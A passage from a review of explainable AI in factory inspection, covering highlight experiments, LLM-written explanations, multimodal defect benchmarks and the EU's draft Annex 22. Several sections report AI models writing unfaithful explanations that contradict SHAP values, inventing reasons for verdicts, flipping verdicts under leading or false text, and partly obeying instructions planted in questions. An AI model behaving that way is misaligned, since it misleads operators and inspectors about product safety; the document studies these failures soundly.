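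The pattern is the same in both experiments, but boxes help and hurt more than twice as much in Experiment 2. When a fault is easy to see, people find it with or without a box, so a box can't help or hurt much. Misplaced highlights therefore do the most harm on hard-to-see faults, which are the ones a plant would most like to have highlighted.

In the second experiment, the researchers replaced four participants, including one who fell asleep and two who got fewer than 1% of the faulty moulds right in the block without boxes. Excluding the last two makes sense for studying visual search, but factories also employ people who struggle to see hairline cracks, and they might gain the most from a correct box.

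### How many misplaced highlights are too many

The two effects can be combined to estimate when boxes stop paying off. Take only the faulty moulds that the AI flags, and let $q$ be the share of them with a misplaced box. With the figures from Experiment 2, the average change in the escape rate, in percentage points, is

$$\Delta(q)=24.8\,q-30.8\,(1-q)$$

This is zero when

$$q=\frac{30.8}{30.8+24.8}\approx0.55$$

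Boxes therefore reduce escapes unless more than about 55% of them are misplaced (58% using the figures from Experiment 1). In both experiments, about 18% of the boxes were misplaced (15 of 85 in Experiment 2), and at that rate boxes cut escapes among flagged faulty moulds from about 32% to 11%.

The 24.8 points come from an experiment in which most boxes were right, so they do not justify installing a method that is wrong half the time. If more than half of the boxes were misplaced, participants would probably notice and start to ignore them, which would shrink both the gain and the loss. If misplaced boxes were very rare, people might stop searching after seeing an empty one. Müller and colleagues cite earlier findings that people depend more on a reliable cue and make more errors when it is occasionally wrong.

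In the worst case, people would pass every faulty mould with a misplaced box. The error rate on those moulds would be 100% instead of 29.3%, a loss of 70.7 points, and the break-even share would fall to about 30%, or about 15% with the smaller gain from Experiment 1. These limits are still generous, but a real method can exceed them, since Grad-CAM's maps in the wafer study had almost no relation to the position of the failed chips.

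Workers on a real line would also adapt to how rare faults are. If one mould in a thousand were faulty, the AI wrongly flagged 1% of the sound ones, and the faulty ones divided up as in Experiment 2, then among 100,000 moulds there would be 999 empty boxes on sound moulds and 15 on faulty ones. A worker would soon learn that an empty box almost always means a false alarm and would pass the mould without searching further. This would be right about 98 times in 100 but would let through nearly all of the 15 faulty moulds. In the experiment, two thirds of the moulds were faulty, so people had good reason to keep looking.

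### The cost of an escape

The calculation also leaves out the cost of errors. Every error in it is an escape, so the 55% stays the same whatever an escape costs, but cost matters when a plant compares boxes with other ways of using the same AI. In Experiment 2, the AI flagged 100 moulds per block, of which 85 were faulty and 15 sound. With boxes, participants passed about 9 of the faulty moulds and rejected 1 of the sound ones. Rejecting every flagged mould would have removed all 85 faulty ones, along with all 15 sound ones.

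The rule thus avoids about 9 escapes but adds 14 false rejects, so it is cheaper whenever an escape costs more than about one and a half times as much as a false reject. This ratio is easy to exceed for food, because an escape can lead to a complaint or a recall. The advantage disappears when faults are rare. If one mould in a thousand were faulty, then to catch 85 faulty moulds the same rule would discard all 999 sound moulds that the AI had flagged by mistake, and the plant would have good reason to have a person check the flagged moulds first.

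Escapes also differ in severity. An undeclared nut could seriously harm someone with an allergy, while a fractured bar would only disappoint a customer. If an explanation method tends to misplace its highlights on one kind of fault, escapes will concentrate there, and an average over all faults will hide the problem. A plant would need to check highlight positions separately for each kind of fault.

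### Can the chocolate and circuit-board results both be right?

At Siemens, workers with heat maps caught more defects than workers without them. Highlights also helped on average in the chocolate experiment, where they halved the errors. However, Müller and colleagues separated the moulds with misplaced highlights from the others, which Senoner and colleagues did not do with their boards.

Roughly one in ten of the Siemens maps could have been wrong without anyone noticing. Workers with heat maps passed about 2 of the 26 defects that the AI had flagged. That would happen if two or three of the 26 maps highlighted the wrong place and the workers reacted like the chocolate inspectors, who passed 1.9% of defects with a correct highlight and 54.1% with a misplaced one. This estimate uses error rates from a different task, so it shows only that the results are compatible. The researchers could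 check it directly by comparing the 26 maps with the known positions of the defects.

Still, the maps at Siemens were probably better than the boxes in Dresden. The score and the map both came from comparing the board with pictures of good boards, so a missing component that lowered the score would normally have shown up on the map too. The AI's verdict was also right on nearly every board, compared with 80% of the moulds, and workers who rarely saw a bad highlight had little chance of being misled by one.

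The form of the highlight may also matter. A heat map colours the whole board and can show several warm spots, so the worker has somewhere else to look if the hottest one turns out to be dust, whereas a box marks a single place. In an older study that Müller and colleagues cite, closed circles around suspected tumours helped readers find tumours inside the circle more than dashed circles or bars did, but made them worse at finding tumours outside it.

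Siemens workers always had a picture of a good board on the screen. In Dresden, only the participants in Experiment 1 could call up a picture of an intact mould, by pressing a key and waiting half a second. Misplaced boxes did less harm in that experiment, but its faults were also easier to see, so the reference picture may not have been the reason. A reference picture probably matters more for a circuit board, whose parts differ, than for 81 nearly identical bars, which can be compared with one another.

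Both groups typically used about half the time they had. Siemens workers took 5 of their roughly 10 seconds per board, and the chocolate participants took 2 to 3 of their 5 seconds. But the Siemens limit applied to the whole session, so a worker could spend 20 seconds on a puzzling board and make up the time later. In Dresden, each trial ended after 5 seconds. About 4% of the trials in Experiment 2 ran out of time, and a participant who had spent a second on an empty box had little time left to search the 80 other bars.

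Experience is the most obvious difference, since the Siemens workers had years of practice with the products and the Dresden volunteers had a short slide presentation. But it cannot be the main reason highlights helped at Siemens, because they also helped untrained people who did the same task online. Experience could still protect against misplaced highlights, since a worker who knows where a component usually fails might check that spot whatever the map shows. Neither study tested this. The clearest test would be to repeat the Siemens experiment with the bright area deliberately moved on a few of the maps.

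Müller's review does not establish how much experience matters, because very few of the studies it covers examined differences between people. The evidence on the AI's accuracy is clearer. In tasks where people judge the image itself, heat maps helped only when the AI was right.

### Borderline chocolate

In both experiments, every mould was clearly either faulty or sound, but real inspectors often have to judge whether a visible flaw is bad enough to reject the product, for example when the filling shows faintly through the coating. In *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, Müller and Knoll tested whether heat maps change such judgements. Participants saw pictures of faulty bars, decided whether to keep or discard each one, and rated how severe the fault was. For half of the pictures, a heat map marked the areas that had led an AI to class the chocolate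 as faulty.

The researchers expected people to discard more chocolate with heat maps, but found no overall effect. With heat maps, people discarded more bars when the fault was large but inconspicuous, and fewer when it was small but conspicuous. This may be because the coloured area changes the apparent size of a fault, making a faint, spread-out flaw look extensive and a small, glaring one look minor. These differences occurred only when people relied entirely on the heat map and did not look at the original picture.

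The published summary of this conference presentation gives no figures, so the size of the shifts is unclear. Even small shifts would matter to a plant, because the line between acceptable and unacceptable products would move depending on the display, and a check of the average reject rate would not reveal it. The finding suggests a simple precaution, showing the original picture first and the heat map only on request, but the study did not test whether that works.

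Müller and colleagues briefly describe another experiment by the group, in which moulds had several faults and the AI highlighted only some of them. Most people still searched for the rest, but a small minority stopped looking once they saw one highlighted fault. This resembles a known problem in radiology, where readers who have found one abnormality tend to overlook a second.

### Remedies for overreliance

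Müller and colleagues suggest teaching users that a correct verdict can come with a wrong explanation. They also suggest improving the system instead of the people, because cutting the search short may be sensible when checking 81 bars is a lot of work. They did not test either suggestion. They note that a plant may do better without highlights if its AI is usually right but its explanation method is poor. Their data support this, since people who saw only the verdict found the fault more often than people who saw a misplaced box.

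The review by Müller points to a third option, which is to add information to the highlight, since a highlight shows where the model found something but not what it found. Several studies did this, for instance by showing similar pictures from the training data, and in all of them the combination helped people more than a plain heat map did. In the chocolate task, a box labeled "fracture" might prompt someone who sees no fracture inside it to look elsewhere. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because researchers often ran these comparisons to demonstrate their own new methods.

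Combining formats also helped in *Fool Me Once?* (2024), in which 85 healthcare practitioners examined chest X-rays with AI advice and an explanation in words, as a heat map, or both. Explanations in words led to significant overreliance, and adding the heat map reduced it. This suggests that a second, independent clue makes people more likely to notice when the first is wrong, though it does not directly solve the chocolate problem, where the highlight itself narrowed the search.

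*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which an explanation could make people trust the AI more, whatever it contained. When the AI was wrong, people performed best with the designs that they liked and trusted least. A plant that chooses between inspection screens by asking workers which one they prefer could therefore pick the one that leads them to miss the most faults. To find out which screen works best, it would have to mix boards or moulds with known faults and misplaced highlights into the normal flow and count how many the workers catch.

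## Explanations written by language models

A highlight shows the inspector where to look but not what is wrong there. Language models could describe the problem in words, and researchers use them in two ways. One is to give a language model the results of another model, such as a table of SHAP values, and have it write sentences about them. The other is to give a photograph of the product to a multimodal model, a language model that also accepts images, which then judges the product and describes the defect itself.

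Written explanations make people feel they understand and trust a system more. There is much less evidence that the explanations are correct. On the main benchmark for multimodal inspection, a specialised model recently beat human experts at choosing the correct description of a defect, but it misjudged whether a product was defective about a quarter of the time.

### A knowledge graph for a robot that places screws

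Bayer, Lohr and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability*, studied a robot arm that puts screws into holes at different angles. Several models use the screw's shape and the arm's attributes to predict whether a placement will succeed. The team stored these models in a knowledge graph, a database of facts that links related items. For example, it links a dataset to the models trained on it, and each model to its task and to explanations such as SHAP values.

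GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, searches the graph step by step:

1. The system sends GPT-4o the user's question and a list of the kinds of item in the graph. GPT-4o returns the relevant kinds, such as "dataset".
2. GPT-4o picks the particular items from which to start.
3. The system returns the facts stored about those items, and GPT-4o requests further ones. The search ends when GPT-4o writes a stop word or a request brings nothing new.
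4. GPT-4o writes an answer from the facts it has collected.

The team chose not to have GPT-4o write formal database queries, which it saw as another source of error. Because the facts are stored in the graph, staff can also update them without retraining the language model.

In one example, a user asked which tasks a dataset from September 2024 influences. The search went from the dataset to the models trained on it, and then to the models' task. GPT-4o answered that the only linked task was screw placement, which matches the answer the team had written beforehand. It added that the models learn from the data how to place screws correctly, which is slightly wrong, since they only predict whether a placement will succeed. The question is a simple lookup, and the answer would not help an operator whose robot had just missed a hole.

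Twenty people with professional experience in AI rated the system's answers on five-point scales for helpfulness and understandability, structure, and length. They rated eight answers from the standpoint of a developer and eight from that of a worker. Scores were middling to high, though raters disagreed more about the worker's answers, and some wanted a short summary first. Bayer and colleagues had checked beforehand that every answer was correct, so the ratings measure only presentation. They write that the explanations support better decisions in manufacturing, but the participants did not use them to make decisions.

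The team also tried 24 questions designed to provoke mistakes. The system usually corrected false premises by citing the graph, and it reliably refused questions that were clearly about other subjects. However, it often offered guidance on actions it could not carry out, and instructions planted in a question sometimes partly overrode its own. When asked which task was easier, it did not ask what "easier" meant. It chose screw picking over screw placement, partly because the graph linked no models to picking, but there may have been none simply because nobody had built one yet. In a plant, the same reasoning would lead the system to draw conclusions about a machine from missing data.

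A project in the United States aims to provide the advice missing from the screw example. Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers* (2026) describes a plan to connect models that spot weld defects to a graph of welding rules. If a model found porosity (small gas holes) in a weld, the system would follow the links to a likely cause, such as moving the electrode too fast, and suggest a change for the welder to check. The team plans to test this at a Pennsylvania manufacturer and to work with General Motors on rebalancing an assembly line, but has not reported results yet.

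### When the sentence contradicts the SHAP value

When a language model puts SHAP values into words, its text may misrepresent the values, which may themselves misrepresent the model being explained. Researchers have measured errors in the text mainly for loan decisions, where the inputs are tabular, much like factory data.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, gave a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, the four factors that mattered most for a loan application, each with a sign showing whether it raised or lowered the risk. The prompt told the model to write two or three sentences about named factors and to leave out numbers. In the case they audited, the text described three factors as raising the risk although the attributions marked them as lowering it. This shows that a restrictive prompt does not guarantee a correct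 explanation, but one case from such a small model does not show how often these errors happen.

Larger models make fewer such mistakes, but the mistakes are not random. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) compared generated text with the SHAP results behind it and found the two most expensive models the most faithful. Where the text reversed the direction of a factor's effect, 86% of the errors presented a factor in the applicant's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. On one German dataset, having no checking account sounds like a bad sign but counted in the applicant's favour, and the models often described it as a disadvantage. The researchers attributed the errors either to the language model's expectations overriding the data or to the text distorting the facts to justify the decision.

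The same could easily happen on a production line. Suppose a moulded part is rejected, and the SHAP values show that its high pressure had made a defect less likely. A language model that has learned from textbooks that high pressure causes defects might still list the pressure as a reason for the rejection. An operator who has learned the same rule would probably believe this and lower the pressure, even though it was helping to prevent defects. The explanation would be plausible but unfaithful, and the operator could not tell this from its wording.

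This kind of error is fairly easy to catch because the text can be compared with the SHAP table. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model reads the finished text and extracts the rank, sign and value that the text implies for each feature. The system compares these with the table, and a second step sends corrections back for a rewrite. A plant that shows generated text to operators should probably run such a check every time. The check does not test whether the SHAP values were faithful to the model.

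### Adding text to a heat map

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* tested how people respond when text accompanies a visual explanation. The researchers recruited 128 people online in August 2026. Their average age was 32, most had a university degree, and 95% used AI at least weekly. Each person saw seven charts or heat maps twice, once with text by GPT-5.6 Sol, a multimodal OpenAI model, and once without. One was a circuit-board heat map from the Siemens study.

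After each picture, participants rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model works and one about trusting its prediction.

| | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|
| Stated understanding, all scenarios | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| Stated trust, all scenarios | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Of the seven, the circuit board had the largest gain in understanding, 0.53 points. People who seldom used explanation tools gained more than those who used them often. An earlier round with 63 other people and text from GPT-4o gave similar results.

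The researchers did not measure performance, and participants did not have to find defects, answer questions about the heat map or decide whether to overrule the AI. The researchers also did not test deliberately wrong texts or verdicts, so the experiment cannot show whether trust rose where the AI deserved it. They acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding. Participants spent only about 5% longer on the pages with the six-part explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant, so many of them may have skimmed it.

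The text for the circuit board was also partly an advertisement. The prompt instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to support the idea of people and AI working together and to include any known gains in accuracy. The text ended with how much heat maps had improved defect detection at Siemens. Participants could reasonably trust the system more after reading this without understanding the heat map any better. As for the board itself, the text advised checking the bright area for a missing, incorrect, misaligned or faulty component, which covers nearly every possible fault.

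### Does the text help anyone decide?

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations affect decisions, which the heat-map experiment had not measured. They used a model that predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turn its SHAP values into prose. Earlier work had rated such prose highly for clarity and plausibility. The same two language models then acted as substitutes for human readers, making 2,730 judgements in five experiments.

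In the first, the stand-ins had to estimate how far off each forecast was, choosing from four ranges of error.

| Information given | Correct | Confidence, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast and its inputs | 35.8% | 3.33 |
| Plus SHAP values and the model's error statistics | 41.7% | 3.81 |
| Plus the written explanation | 39.2% | 3.92 |

The text did not improve accuracy in this experiment or the other four. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the text inflates confidence, but most of the rise here had already come from the numbers, and the further rise with the text was not statistically significant. Their better evidence is a control with placebo text, which showed that the presence of text raised confidence regardless of its content.

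The last experiment is the most worrying for a factory. The researchers fed the forecasting model abnormal inputs, and the stand-ins seemed to flag its unreliable forecasts less often when they had a written explanation. The explanations gave sensible-sounding reasons for inputs that should have raised suspicion. A drifting temperature sensor on a moulding machine would cause the same problem. The operator would read a coherent explanation of the part's failure based on a temperature that the machine never reached.

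These results may not apply to human operators, though, since a welder who knows the machine might notice what GPT-4o missed. Using the same two models to write and read the explanations could also distort the results. The study is a good reason to run the experiment with people, and until someone does, it is unknown how much people in factories over-rely on written explanations.

### Asking a chatbot instead of reading a dashboard

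Operators can also ask a language model questions themselves. *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot based on GPT-4o against a commercial dashboard of charts and tables, using the same invented factory data for both. The 20 participants came from universities in Italy and the United Kingdom, and 18 had studied computer science. Each solved four tasks, two with each interface. Two tasks required finding a fact, and the other two required a decision, such as choosing the cutting machine that would save the most money if it switched itself off when idle.

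On that cutting-machine task, people with the chatbot took about 46% less time and made better choices. They were also about 41% faster on one of the factual tasks. On the other two tasks, the differences in time and accuracy were not statistically significant, though the dashboard group was somewhat faster on the harder one, choosing machines for an urgent order. Each comparison had only ten people per group, so it could easily miss a real difference. The chatbot did best where it could do the searching and arithmetic that dashboard users had to do by hand.

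The participants' opinions were clearer than their results. Twelve rated the chatbot more useful, and two rated the dashboard more useful. When speed mattered, 15 would choose the chatbot and 3 would choose the dashboard. When confidence in the answer mattered, 18 would choose the dashboard, two would use both, and nobody would choose only the chatbot. Interviews suggest this was because the dashboard let people see the underlying values, whereas some people repeated questions to the chatbot to find out whether its answer would change.

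This caution is encouraging, but computer scientists know more than most people about how language models fail, and an operator without that background might not think to ask twice. One of the researchers holds a senior position at the dashboard's maker and others on the team built the chatbot, so the team had an interest in both tools. Several participants wanted both interfaces together. That seems a sensible design for a plant, because the chatbot could find a number and the dashboard could show where it came from.

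### Models that inspect the picture themselves

An inspector can give a multimodal model a photograph and ask whether the product is defective, and if so where and how, without a separate detector or heat map. MMAD, the standard benchmark for this, has 8,366 images from MVTec AD and three other collections, with 39,672 multiple-choice questions covering seven tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four of the tasks and the average over all seven.

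| | Defective or not | Type of defect | Location | Description | Average, seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 95.2 | 75.0 | 92.3 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 73.9 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0 | 64.9 | 62.3 | 76.0 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.1 | 62.3 | 60.3 | 69.1 | 74.5 |
| EVAD | 78.9 | 76.0 | 71.6 | 78.2 | 81.4 |
| Anomaly-LR | 75.4 | 82.7 | 81.6 | 89.3 | 87.1 |

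The last row comes from *Industrial Anomaly Detection via Defect-Grounded Reasoning in Visual Latent Space* (Yeh, Chang and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from *Inspect Before You Decide* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The comparison leaves out the newest commercial models, which may well do better. Anomaly-LR had an advantage because its developers trained it on about a fifth of MMAD and tested it on the rest, which shows the same kinds of product.

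Anomaly-LR's average score is slightly higher than the human experts', but the average gives identifying the product the same weight as detecting a defect. Anomaly-LR leads the experts by about 12 points on recognising objects and 13 on questions about them, but trails by almost 20 on whether there is a defect. GPT-5.5 answered 70% of the defect questions correctly, where guessing would get half right.

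A model can do well on descriptions and badly on detection because a question about what a defect looks like implies that there is one. The model only has to pick the best of the listed answers, and it may do so correctly even for a product it would have passed. False rejections also matter. If Anomaly-LR's mistakes were spread evenly across good and defective products, it would reject about a quarter of the good ones, and it could describe a nonexistent defect in each.

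EVAD, the method of Chen and colleagues, made a model better at identifying the type of defect but, on one dataset, slightly worse at detecting whether there was one. It adds a search to Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The model first gives a verdict on the whole picture, then examines up to three suspicious regions and up to 16 more, zooming in for detail or out for context. It scores the evidence for and against a defect in each region, and reconsiders its verdict using the strongest three. On images from VisA, one of MMAD's four sources, this raised accuracy on the type of defect from 58.4% to 73.1% but lowered accuracy on whether there was a defect from 82.4% to 80.8%. On MVTec AD, both improved, and the search corrected 38 missed defects and 17 false alarms while introducing 9 false alarms and 5 missed defects.

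### From multiple choice to a written report

*RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models with open questions about 410 images, because inspectors do not get a list of possible answers. GPT-5 graded the models' answers against reference answers that people had checked. Most of the models were small enough to run on a device in the factory, which avoids sending confidential pictures to an outside company. The best of these, Qwen3-VL-4B, got 88% of the multiple-choice questions right, but only 73% of its written answers reached the pass mark of 3 out of 5. Gemini 3 Flash, a larger Google model included for reference, averaged 3.7 overall, but only 2.7 on defects in cables, transistors and circuit boards when it had no picture of a good product for comparison.

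GPT-5 also gave separate marks for technical accuracy, completeness, relevance, and style and clarity. The small models scored substantially lower on accuracy and completeness than on relevance and style. A reader who judges a report by its writing would therefore overestimate its accuracy.

The wording of a question can also change a model's verdict. One model correctly described frayed copper wires when asked neutrally whether a cable had any defects, but described the same cable as clean and intact when asked to confirm that it had no major defects. A hurried inspector is quite likely to ask the second question. A plant could avoid the problem by building a neutrally worded question into the software instead of letting each inspector type one.

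### A right verdict with an invented reason

When one model produces both a verdict and a description, the description may not be the reason for the verdict. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) tested 12 multimodal models on spotting differences between pictures. Some models correctly reported that two pictures differed but described a made-up difference, such as a shift in position when a colour had changed. Others answered yes both when asked whether the pictures were the same and when asked whether they were different.

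The MMAD scores all measure plausibility, meaning whether a description fits the defect, rather than faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues come a little closer to measuring faithfulness with Anomaly-LR, a model that writes a short account of the whole picture, goes through eight internal steps that training had tied to the defective region, and then answers. On one picture of a candle, the smaller of its two versions gave the defect 19.5 times as much attention as an even spread would have, compared with 4.4 times for the model it was built from. But one picture is little evidence, and attention to the right place does not prove that the answer depended on it. In the larger version, removing the eight steps and retraining lowered average accuracy only from 87.12% to 87.03%, so nearly all of the gain over the original model came from ordinary training on text and answers.

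Text can even outweigh the image in a model's judgement. In an example from *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), three models received a photograph of a bottle from MVTec AD with a chipped rim, alongside a picture of a good bottle. All three identified the defect, with probabilities of about 97% to 99%. The researchers then added a sentence stating that the rim was not chipped. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, lowered its probability of a defect to 10.7%, another to 17.6%, and both passed the bottle. The third still rejected it, at 87.5%. This is a single bottle, but it suggests a risk for any system in which one model writes a description and another uses it to check the product, because the second model may follow the description even when the photograph contradicts it.

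A plant could test whether a model's written explanation matches its reasons for rejecting a product. Staff would take photographs of rejected products, digitally repair the defect named in each explanation, and have the model judge the images again. If the model rejected a bottle for a chip and still rejected it after the repair, the chip was not its only reason, and may not have been a reason at all. To check whether text can change the model's verdict, staff could also attach false descriptions to a few pictures of known defects and count how many the model then passed.

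## The European Union's Annex 22 on AI in medicine manufacturing

Draft European Union rules would bar medicine makers from using language models to decide whether a product is fit to ship. The draft, Annex 22, would add a part on artificial intelligence to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), which set out how companies must make, test and document medicines. National inspectors visit factories to check that they follow the guidelines. The draft would also require makers to record which features led to a model's decisions, using methods such as SHAP values and heat maps.

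### Still a draft in late 2026

The European Commission and PIC/S, an international network of medicine inspectorates, published the draft in July 2025 and took comments until October. In meeting notes from February 2026, the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) counted about 1,300 comments and expected a final document by the end of the year. Under EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), inspectors are due to send the final text to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026. Publication is now expected in early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) from a June meeting.

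On 4 November 2026, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described Annex 22 as a consultation draft. The latest text is therefore the six-page July 2025 version, published as PIC/S's *Annex 22*. The wording may change, most likely in the rules on which models companies may use.

### Which models it covers

The annex applies to "critical" uses, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It covers models that learned from data, do not change during use, and always give the same output for the same input. The random forest for crimps would qualify once its makers had frozen it. So would an anomaly detector such as PatchCore, as long as nobody added images to its memory bank during use.

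Under the draft, companies should not use any other kind of model for critical decisions, and it excludes generative AI and large language models by name. They may use such models for non-critical work if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

The draft excludes language models because it requires identical outputs. It would still exclude a language model set to always choose the most likely next word, even though that setting removes most of the variation in its outputs.

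### A camera that rejects vials

Suppose a company fills glass vials with an injectable liquid. A camera photographs each vial, and a frozen neural network, which replaces human inspectors, rejects vials with cracked glass, floating particles or a badly seated stopper. Because a missed crack could harm a patient, the use is critical, and the company would have to keep roughly the following records.

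| Record | What it would contain | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Vial sizes, normal variations such as air bubbles, defects to catch, known limitations | An expert on the filling process, before testing |
| Acceptance criteria | Required detection rate for each type of defect, permitted rate of false rejects | The same kind of expert, before testing |
| Test data | Photographs, verified labels, reasons for selecting them, a log of access and, where relevant, the vials themselves | Staff who did not train the network |
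| Test results | Verdict, confidence score and contributing features for the test vials, and any departure from the plan | Reviewers whom the draft does not specify |
| Operation | Changes to the camera, lighting, vials or software, and regular checks of performance and of the incoming pictures | Not specified |

If the company buys the camera with the network already trained, it must still obtain and review the documentation. It can't simply refer an inspector to the supplier.

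The demands on test data are the strictest part of the draft. The test vials must cover common and rare variations, and each subgroup must be large enough for reliable statistics, although the draft sets no numbers. Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that the network catches at least a share $p$ of cracked vials, and it catches every cracked vial in the test. The number of vials $n$ then has to satisfy

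$$p^n\le0.05$$

To show a detection rate of 95%, the company needs 59 cracked vials. To show 99%, it needs 299, or about 900 for the same assurance on all three defects. These must be different vials from those used in training, because PIC/S generally rules out reusing the same physical objects. Using different vials would prevent the leakage that inflated the bearing scores. The draft also discourages computer-generated test data, so the company would probably have to make many of its defective vials by hand.

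The network must do at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company has to know how many defects its human inspectors catch. In the trade-press commentary *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) thinks most organisations have never measured this. A company could do so by mixing vials with known defects into the inspectors' normal work.

### Confidence scores and human review

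During testing, the system should log the network's confidence in each verdict where applicable. If the confidence is very low, the company should consider having the network output "undecided". A vial scored 0.97 for "cracked" would then go to the reject bin, while one scored 0.52 could go to a person. This works only if the scores match how often the network is right. Of 1,000 verdicts at 97% confidence, about 970 should be correct. The draft does not include this check, though the logged scores would make it easy.

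Alternatively, the network could advise an inspector, who makes the decision. The company may then test the network less, but it must describe the inspector's responsibility and monitor the inspector's training and consistency "like any other manual process". It must also keep records of the review, and for a critical process this may mean that people check every output. Pharmaceutical Online calls this a trade and considers it harder to show that a person reviews consistently, because most teams have more practice testing software. The chocolate experiment, in which people overruled correct verdicts when a box was in the wrong place, supports this concern.

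### What the passage on explainability requires

During testing, the system should record which features led to each decision, such as a rejection. Where applicable, companies should highlight the key factors with feature attribution (the draft gives SHAP values and LIME as examples) or with visual tools such as heat maps. LIME explains a single decision by fitting a simple model that approximates the black-box model for similar inputs. Before the company approves the test results, someone must review the features to check that the model relies on relevant ones.

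For a cracked vial in the test set, the file would therefore hold the photograph, the model's classification, the confidence score and probably a heat map. The reviewer would check that the map is brightest at the crack and not at a reflection on the glass.

This duty covers only testing. No clause requires the company to save an explanation for each vial it rejects or ships during production. If a hospital finds a crack months later, the file will show how the network treated the test vials but not why it passed the cracked one. If the company had also kept the production photograph, it could run the frozen network again and get the same verdict. The explanation might still differ slightly, because RISE and most SHAP software use random sampling. The draft requires repeatable verdicts but not repeatable explanations, so a careful company would also record the explanation method, its settings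 and its random seed.

### Would the recorded features show that the network is sound?

The best argument for recording features is that a well-run test can miss a bad shortcut. Suppose technicians crack vials on purpose for training and testing, and mark each one with a small dot of ink to keep it separate from the stock. The network could learn to reject vials with a dot. It would then pass the test perfectly, even if no vial was used for both training and testing, but miss cracked vials on the production line, which have no dot. A heat map that is brightest at the dot would expose the problem.

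A map that is brightest at the crack is much weaker evidence. Grad-CAM's maps in the wafer study had almost no relation to the failed chips, and the map of a network that relies on fine pixel noise may show no suspicious spot. The reviewer can judge only whether the explanation is plausible, and the draft does not require a test of whether it is faithful. Attribution is also not evidence of what caused the cracks.

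The number of maps reviewed also matters, and the draft leaves it to the company's judgement of risk. If the dot caused 5% of the rejections and the reviewer looked at 20 random maps, the reviewer would have about a 36% chance of seeing no suspicious map, even if every map were faithful. With 100 maps, that chance would be under 1%. Because the company knows where the defects in its test vials are, software could compare every map with the known position and report the results for each type of defect.

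Defects that the network misses are the most dangerous errors, and explanations help least with them. A heat map for a cracked vial that the network passed may have no bright area to examine. Pharmaceutical Online describes a similar failure in software that rated the risk of incidents at medicine plants. Each rating looked reasonable to the staff who approved it, but the ratings for one packaging site were never above medium. The model had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and gave low ratings when words such as "sterile" were absent. Highlighting words in a single report would probably not have revealed this, because the cause was a missing word. Staff found the problem by comparing several months of ratings by site.

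The company could strengthen its file by digitally repairing the cracks in the photographs and erasing suspicious details such as the dot, then checking whether the network still rejects the vials. If it stops rejecting them when the dot is erased, it was using the dot as a shortcut. Editing can leave traces that affect the network, so the company should make similar edits to photographs of good vials as a control. An inspector could interpret these results without trusting any attribution method. The heat maps would still help the company decide what to erase, but by themselves they are weak evidence that a network is safe to use.

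### What industry and regulators argued

Most of the argument has been about the models the draft excludes. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) asked regulators to allow adaptive models, probabilistic models and language models in critical uses if companies evaluate them rigorously and justify them by risk. It argued that a ban would hold back innovation and that dividing uses into critical and non-critical oversimplifies risk. It also objected that the draft does not define "direct impact", which could lead cautious companies to apply the rules too widely.

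ISPE wanted the annex to state what regulators expect and let companies choose the method. It proposed deleting most of the rules on keeping test data separate because they may be very difficult to apply. It also proposed replacing routine checks of every output with automated monitoring that alerts experts to anomalies. It proposed no change to the clauses on explainability, although they are among the few that name specific techniques.

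The request to loosen the rules on test data seems the weakest of these, given how often the bearing researchers let training data leak into their tests. The objection to judging models by type is stronger. In *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output in a Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP)*, on ISPE's blog, Klimas argues that what matters is whether AI faces the same standard as people. Human inspectors' judgments also vary, and a company could measure a language model's variation by showing it the same vials many times.

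Drapeau points to harder problems. A company that rents a language model usually can't inspect its training data, so it can't prove that the test cases were new to the model. The supplier may change the model without notice. The model's explanations may also misrepresent how it reached its answers. For a vial camera, proving that the test cases are new is the easiest of these problems to solve, because the draft allows companies to collect test data after training, and photographs of newly made vials would qualify. A company could also prevent unannounced changes by running a downloadable model on its own computers. It would still have no reliable explanation of the model's answers, and benchmark results give little reason to prefer a language model to a specialised detector for this job.

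Regulators have not decided whether to judge models by their impact and the available safeguards instead of by whether their output is probabilistic. Brendan Cuddy, chair of the inspectors' working group, said in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026) that the drafting group would make that decision. He also acknowledged the demand for clearer expectations on training data and bias. The draft has two sections on test data and none on training data.

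EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to collect evidence on safeguards. *Good manufacturing practice*, the workshop's web page, lists questions about whether safeguards can reliably catch invented data, what happens when a safeguard fails, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI whatever the safeguards. The regulators were particularly concerned with uses where errors are hard to detect but could seriously affect patients, a description that fits vial inspection.

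### When the AI Act applies

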